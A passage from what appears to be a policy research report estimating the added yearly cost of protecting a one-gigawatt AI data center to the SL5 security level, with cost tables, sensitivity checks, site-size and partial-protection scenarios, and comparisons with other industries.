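where *P* is the yearly cost of physical and network protection, *x* is the extra computing needed, *C* is the ordinary site cost of $8.5 billion, and *O* covers security staff, late opening and products that don't exist yet. In the middle case, *P* is $674 million, *x* is 8.8 percent and *O* is $164 million.

| Cost per year, in millions | Low | Middle | High | Main inputs |
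|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and its shielding | $74 | $390 | $1,560 | Army Corps and NSA budgets; floor area assumed |
| Rack enclosures | $31 | $167 | $500 | Low from MIRI; others assumed |
| Guards and escorts | $43 | $86 | $316 | Assumed posts, visits and pay |
| Network equipment | $6 | $31 | $187 | Assumed |
| Replacement computing | $204 | $748 | $1,968 | Chip tests; low assumed |
| Protection for the replacement computing | $4 | $59 | $593 | Calculated from the rows above |
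| Security staff | $29 | $73 | $146 | Anthropic's staffing and accounts; size of increase assumed |
| Late opening | $0 | $31 | $234 | Epoch AI's costs; length of delay assumed |
| Missing products | $24 | $60 | $500 | Assumed |
| **Total** | **$415** | **$1,645** | **$6,004** | |
| **Share of $8.5 billion** | **4.9%** | **19.4%** | **70.6%** | |

### Where the values come from

The low value for the building assumes that one million square feet are hardened at $570 per square foot, the bottom of the range from the Army Corps of Engineers' guidance. At 50 square feet per rack, the racks need about 350,000 square feet, which leaves room for offices, storage and network equipment. The middle value is $3 billion of extra construction, near the center of the range for hardening all the buildings. The high value adds another $12 billion, doubling the construction cost, as the comparison with the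 NSA's Fort Meade computing center would suggest. Multiplying each added cost by Epoch AI's factor of 0.13 gives an annual cost.

The only public estimate of parts costs for shielded rack enclosures seems to be in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The paper considers how inspectors could enforce an international AI agreement by tapping a data center's cables. The taps are useless if the owner can smuggle data out by radio, through power lines or as sound in the cooling pipes, so the design surrounds each group of eight racks with sheet metal, filters, sensors and jammers. If mass-produced, the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks.

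The low value uses the upper end of that range. SL5 enclosures would probably cost more, because MIRI's design tolerates leaks of a few kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, a fairly small model of 70 billion parameters would take more than three years to leak, but an encryption key would take less than a second. The design also relies on the owner's fear of getting caught, which may not deter a foreign intelligence service. It avoids the NSA specification that the SL5 draft cites, because cooling air, power cables and optical links would make such strong shielding complicated. The middle and high values assume $100,000 and $300,000 per rack, and all three assume that the enclosures last only as long as the chips.

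**Guards and escorts.** The three cases have 20, 40 and 85 permanent guard posts, each costing $1 million a year. Two escorts accompany each two-hour repair. At one visit per rack per month, escorts cost $46 million a year, about twice the earlier figure for a Vera Rubin site because this site has almost twice as many racks. The low case has half as many visits and the high case has five times as many.

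**Network equipment.** Isolated storage, staging areas, bandwidth limiters and paired encryptors have no public combined price. The low and middle values assume 0.1 and 0.5 percent of computing equipment costs. The high value assumes 3 percent, which would allow for one of MIRI's more expensive measures, converting every optical signal to electricity and back at the edge of each group of racks so that nobody can hide a second signal in the fiber. For training, MIRI expects this conversion to cost a single-digit percentage of the server price.

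**Security staff.** The estimate is 0.3 percent of compute spending in the low case, 0.9 percent in the middle case and 1.7 percent in the high case. This range was calculated from Anthropic's staffing for ASL-3. Using it for SL5 assumes that the developer hires about as many additional security employees as Anthropic planned to have in total. Outside audits would add little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts the most demanding kind, with continuous access and specialized technical checks, at several million dollars a year. An audit costing $5 million would add 0.06 percent to the site's cost.

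**Replacement computing.** In the middle case, training loses 10 percent of its throughput, in line with Asad and Grunseid's better training result, and inference loses 4 percent, in line with Nvidia's average. The high case uses 21 percent for training, from Verma and Drean's test of full fine-tuning, and 14 percent for inference, from a test with short replies. The low case assumes that better chips and software cut the losses to 3 percent for training and 1 percent for inference.

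The "Late opening" row is zero if the builders finish the shielding before the site gets power. The middle value is for a three-month delay with chip deliveries postponed to match, and the high value is for the same delay with the chips sitting idle throughout.

**Missing products.** This row covers the cost of developing products such as RAND's sealed module for model weights. The LessWrong post *Implications of the AI security gap* suggests that researchers at a leading company probably use too many programs to meet RAND's limits easily, so replacing outside software could add to this cost. The low case assumes a $500 million development program shared across five gigawatts of computing. The middle case assumes $1 billion, enough to employ about 400 people for two years at Anthropic's average pay, shared across four gigawatts. In the high case, one site bears the whole $1 billion and also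 scraps an extra 1 percent of its equipment each year because technicians can't repair sealed hardware.

Each cost is meant to appear in only one row. The building prices already include security labor during construction, so the guard row leaves it out. Encryption between chips is counted as lost throughput rather than network equipment. The delay row counts wasted capital but not the lost profit in the Carnegie model, because the two would overlap. Some power filters may be counted in both the building and enclosure rows, but the overlap should be small.

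### Which inputs change the result most

The table below shows the estimate with one row at a time set to its low or high value and the others kept at their middle values. The cost of protecting the replacement computing adjusts automatically.

| Row changed | Total share with low value | Total share with high value |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement computing | 12.5% | 34.9% |
| Building and its shielding | 15.3% | 34.3% |
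| Missing products | 18.9% | 24.5% |
| Rack enclosures | 17.6% | 23.6% |
| Guards and escorts | 18.8% | 22.3% |
| Late opening | 19.0% | 21.7% |
| Network equipment | 19.0% | 21.4% |
| Security staff | 18.8% | 20.2% |

Lost throughput and construction account for most of the estimated cost. A test of protected training across several racks could therefore change the total far more than a better estimate of guard numbers would. The earlier rough calculation suggested that slower transfers between servers might make each training step 20 percent longer. If so, replacement computing would cost about $2 billion a year, slightly more than the high value in the table.

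The two large costs in the table differ in how much the developer can reduce them after the site opens. It can still rewrite its software to recover throughput, but it must settle the building's shape and the shield's position before construction starts.

The rows are unlikely to all reach their high values at once. If their errors are unrelated, squaring each row's effect on the total, adding the squares and taking the square root gives a rough combined range of about 11 to 42 percent. But the errors are probably related, because a strict reading of the SL5 draft would make the building, the enclosures and the chips all more expensive, so the realistic range is somewhat wider.

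The lifespan of the chips has only a small effect on the middle share. If they last three years, the site costs $13 billion a year and the share falls to about 17 percent. If they last seven years, the site costs $7 billion a year and the share rises to about 21 percent. The range is narrow because the cost of lost throughput rises and falls with the cost of the chips. A higher purchase price also has a small effect. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives $35 billion to $60 billion as the cost of building a gigawatt, using data from Epoch AI and Nvidia, and about $1 billion a year as the cost of running it. Epoch AI's $38 billion is near the bottom of that range. If a site cost more only because its chips did, the building's share would fall while the share for lost throughput stayed the same.

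A shortage of chips would have a much larger effect. The estimate values lost throughput at what an owner pays for more computing, but a developer that can't get more chips loses the output itself. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that a year's rent for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, at on-demand prices, is well above the full cost of installing the rack and running it for a year. At the $10 per chip-hour and 70 percent use assumed in the Carnegie model, half a million chips would earn about $31 billion a year. In the middle case, the site loses 8 percent of that, or $2.5 billion. Using this lost revenue instead of the cost of replacement chips raises the overhead from 19 to 39 percent.

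A longer delay, of one year, would raise the total to 27 percent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a 100-megawatt site a year late would lose $543 million. Ten times that sum for a one-gigawatt site, spread over the life of the building, comes to about $700 million a year.

The estimate leaves out the cost of slower research. A 10 percent slowdown could cost this site up to $630 million a year in extra research computing, bringing the total to nearly 27 percent. A 25 percent slowdown could bring it to 42 percent. Thiergart warned that dividing up information as strictly as US government programs do would impose "prohibitive productivity costs" on AI companies. If she is right, slower research could cost a developer that adopted those rules more than any item in the table.

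It also leaves out rules on where parts come from, which would add 7 to 8.5 percentage points if they made servers and networks 10 percent more expensive.

### Smaller and larger sites

More than 90 percent of the middle total grows with the amount of computing, so the cost per unit of computing is only slightly lower at a larger site. The main exceptions are guard posts, some network equipment and developing the missing products.

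The next table assumes 15 guard posts at 100 megawatts, 40 at one gigawatt and 80 at five gigawatts. It treats half of the one-gigawatt network cost as fixed and uses $8.5 million per megawatt for every size. The figure in Epoch AI's earlier model of a 100-megawatt site is higher partly because that model used older servers, so the difference doesn't show the effect of size alone.

| Size of site | Ordinary annual cost | Overhead if the developer has other sites | Overhead if this is its only site |
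|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | $0.85 billion | 23% | 55% |
| One gigawatt | $8.5 billion | 19% | 21% |
| Five gigawatts | $42.5 billion | 19% | 19% |

A developer with only one site pays for the whole $1 billion development program, which comes to $240 million a year. It also employs at least the 100 security staff that RAND suggests for SL4. At 100 megawatts, the program alone costs 28 percent as much as the site. A small developer could avoid most of that cost by buying products that larger developers or the government had already paid to design.

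A developer with a five-gigawatt site could train a very large model there without carrying encrypted disks between weight enclaves, an advantage the percentages don't include. But the developer would have more to lose from a power failure or an attack on that site.

### Protecting only part of the computing

A developer could save more by protecting fewer machines. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* doesn't require rack enclosures or self-protecting chips outside weight enclaves, although the rest of the SL5 Network still needs hardened buildings.

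| What the developer protects | Overhead for the whole site |
|---|---|
| All computing in weight enclaves | 19.4% |
| All computing in Red Zones, 30% of it in weight enclaves | 11.3% |
| 80% in Red Zones, including 30% in weight enclaves | 10.2% |
| Only the 30% in weight enclaves | 7.5% |

In these cases, the enclave runs the same mix of training and inference as the whole site. If the enclave ran only finished models, the lowest figure would fall to about 6 percent.

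These results are higher than the figures in the earlier illustration, which used round numbers to explain the formula. It assumed that Red Zones add 1 cent per dollar of protected computing and that enclaves add a further 5 cents. The middle values here imply about 6 cents for Red Zones and a further 11 cents for enclaves, and they replace the earlier figures.

The savings depend on which models need protection. The draft lets AI-generated experiments run outside the enclaves, in confined parts of the SL5 Network. It also suggests that a covered model could write high-level plans for less capable models to carry out there. This would suit a company that mainly uses its best model for research. A company that sells access to its best model would have to put every machine serving it in an enclave, and those machines make up a third of this site's computing.

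The physical layout could also reduce the savings. The task force hasn't decided whether a weight enclave needs its own racks, room or building, or how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share. A few separate racks inside an existing hall would be easy to arrange. If each enclave needs its own building and cooling plant, the developer has to decide years ahead how much computing to put in enclaves, and it can't easily expand them later.

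The cheapest option, at 7.5 percent, protects the least because it secures only the model weights. It leaves most research systems in ordinary buildings, where an intruder could still learn how the company trains its models.

Another option is a separate site that only runs finished models, as RAND proposes for national security work. At one gigawatt, its overhead would be about 14 percent, assuming a 4 percent throughput loss and the other middle values unchanged.

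### Published totals and ratios from other industries

The nearest published figure for SL5 is Nevo's "tens of billions" for full-scale government sites. Under the middle assumptions, a protected one-gigawatt site would cost about $46 billion to build, including the replacement computing, compared with $38 billion for an ordinary one. The protected site would cost about $40 billion in the low case and $66 billion in the high case. All three estimates fit Nevo's description, so we can't use it to tell which is most accurate.

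American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) proposes a much lower ratio. It calls for an additional $2 billion in cyber and physical defenses by 2030 alongside at least $500 billion in computing, so security would cost only 0.4 percent as much as the computing. But the proposal is mainly about keeping data centers running through attacks and power failures, and it doesn't mention SL4 or SL5. Its cited source for the $2 billion is a property adviser's guide to data center prices. At the same ratio, a $38 billion site would spend about $150 million on security, or one-twentieth of the extra construction cost in the middle case.

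Rental prices suggest the opposite. Creative Strategies' *Confidential AI* reports that customers in regulated industries have paid about 20 to 30 percent more for confidential computing than for comparable standard service, though the consultancy calls this a "working estimate". Confidential computing corresponds only to the replacement-computing row, which costs 9 percent in the middle case, so the premium is not comparable to the middle total of 19 percent, even though the figures are close. Rental prices also reflect what customers will pay to satisfy auditors, and may include a substantial profit for the provider.

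Surveys often report security spending as a share of a company's technology budget, but applying that share to an AI site would be misleading. An ordinary technology budget covers many employees, laptops and software licenses, each of which needs some protection, whereas computing equipment accounts for 70 to 85 percent of the annual cost of Epoch AI's site. As an illustration, a 10 percent share for security would come to $850 million a year if applied to the whole site, but $130 million to $250 million if applied only to the costs other than computing equipment. Neither figure includes lost throughput, which ordinary security budgets don't record.

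A nuclear reactor also has to withstand an armed attack, but it doesn't contain $26 billion of equipment that needs replacing every five years. If a plant spent $300 million a year on operations, including $30 million on guards, the guards would take up 10 percent of its operating budget. The same guards would add less than 0.4 percent to the cost of the AI site. These amounts are hypothetical, and Mitch and colleagues' comparison of security regimes has no real ratio to use instead, because they rate how well each option for AI limits the burden on industry only as low, medium or high.
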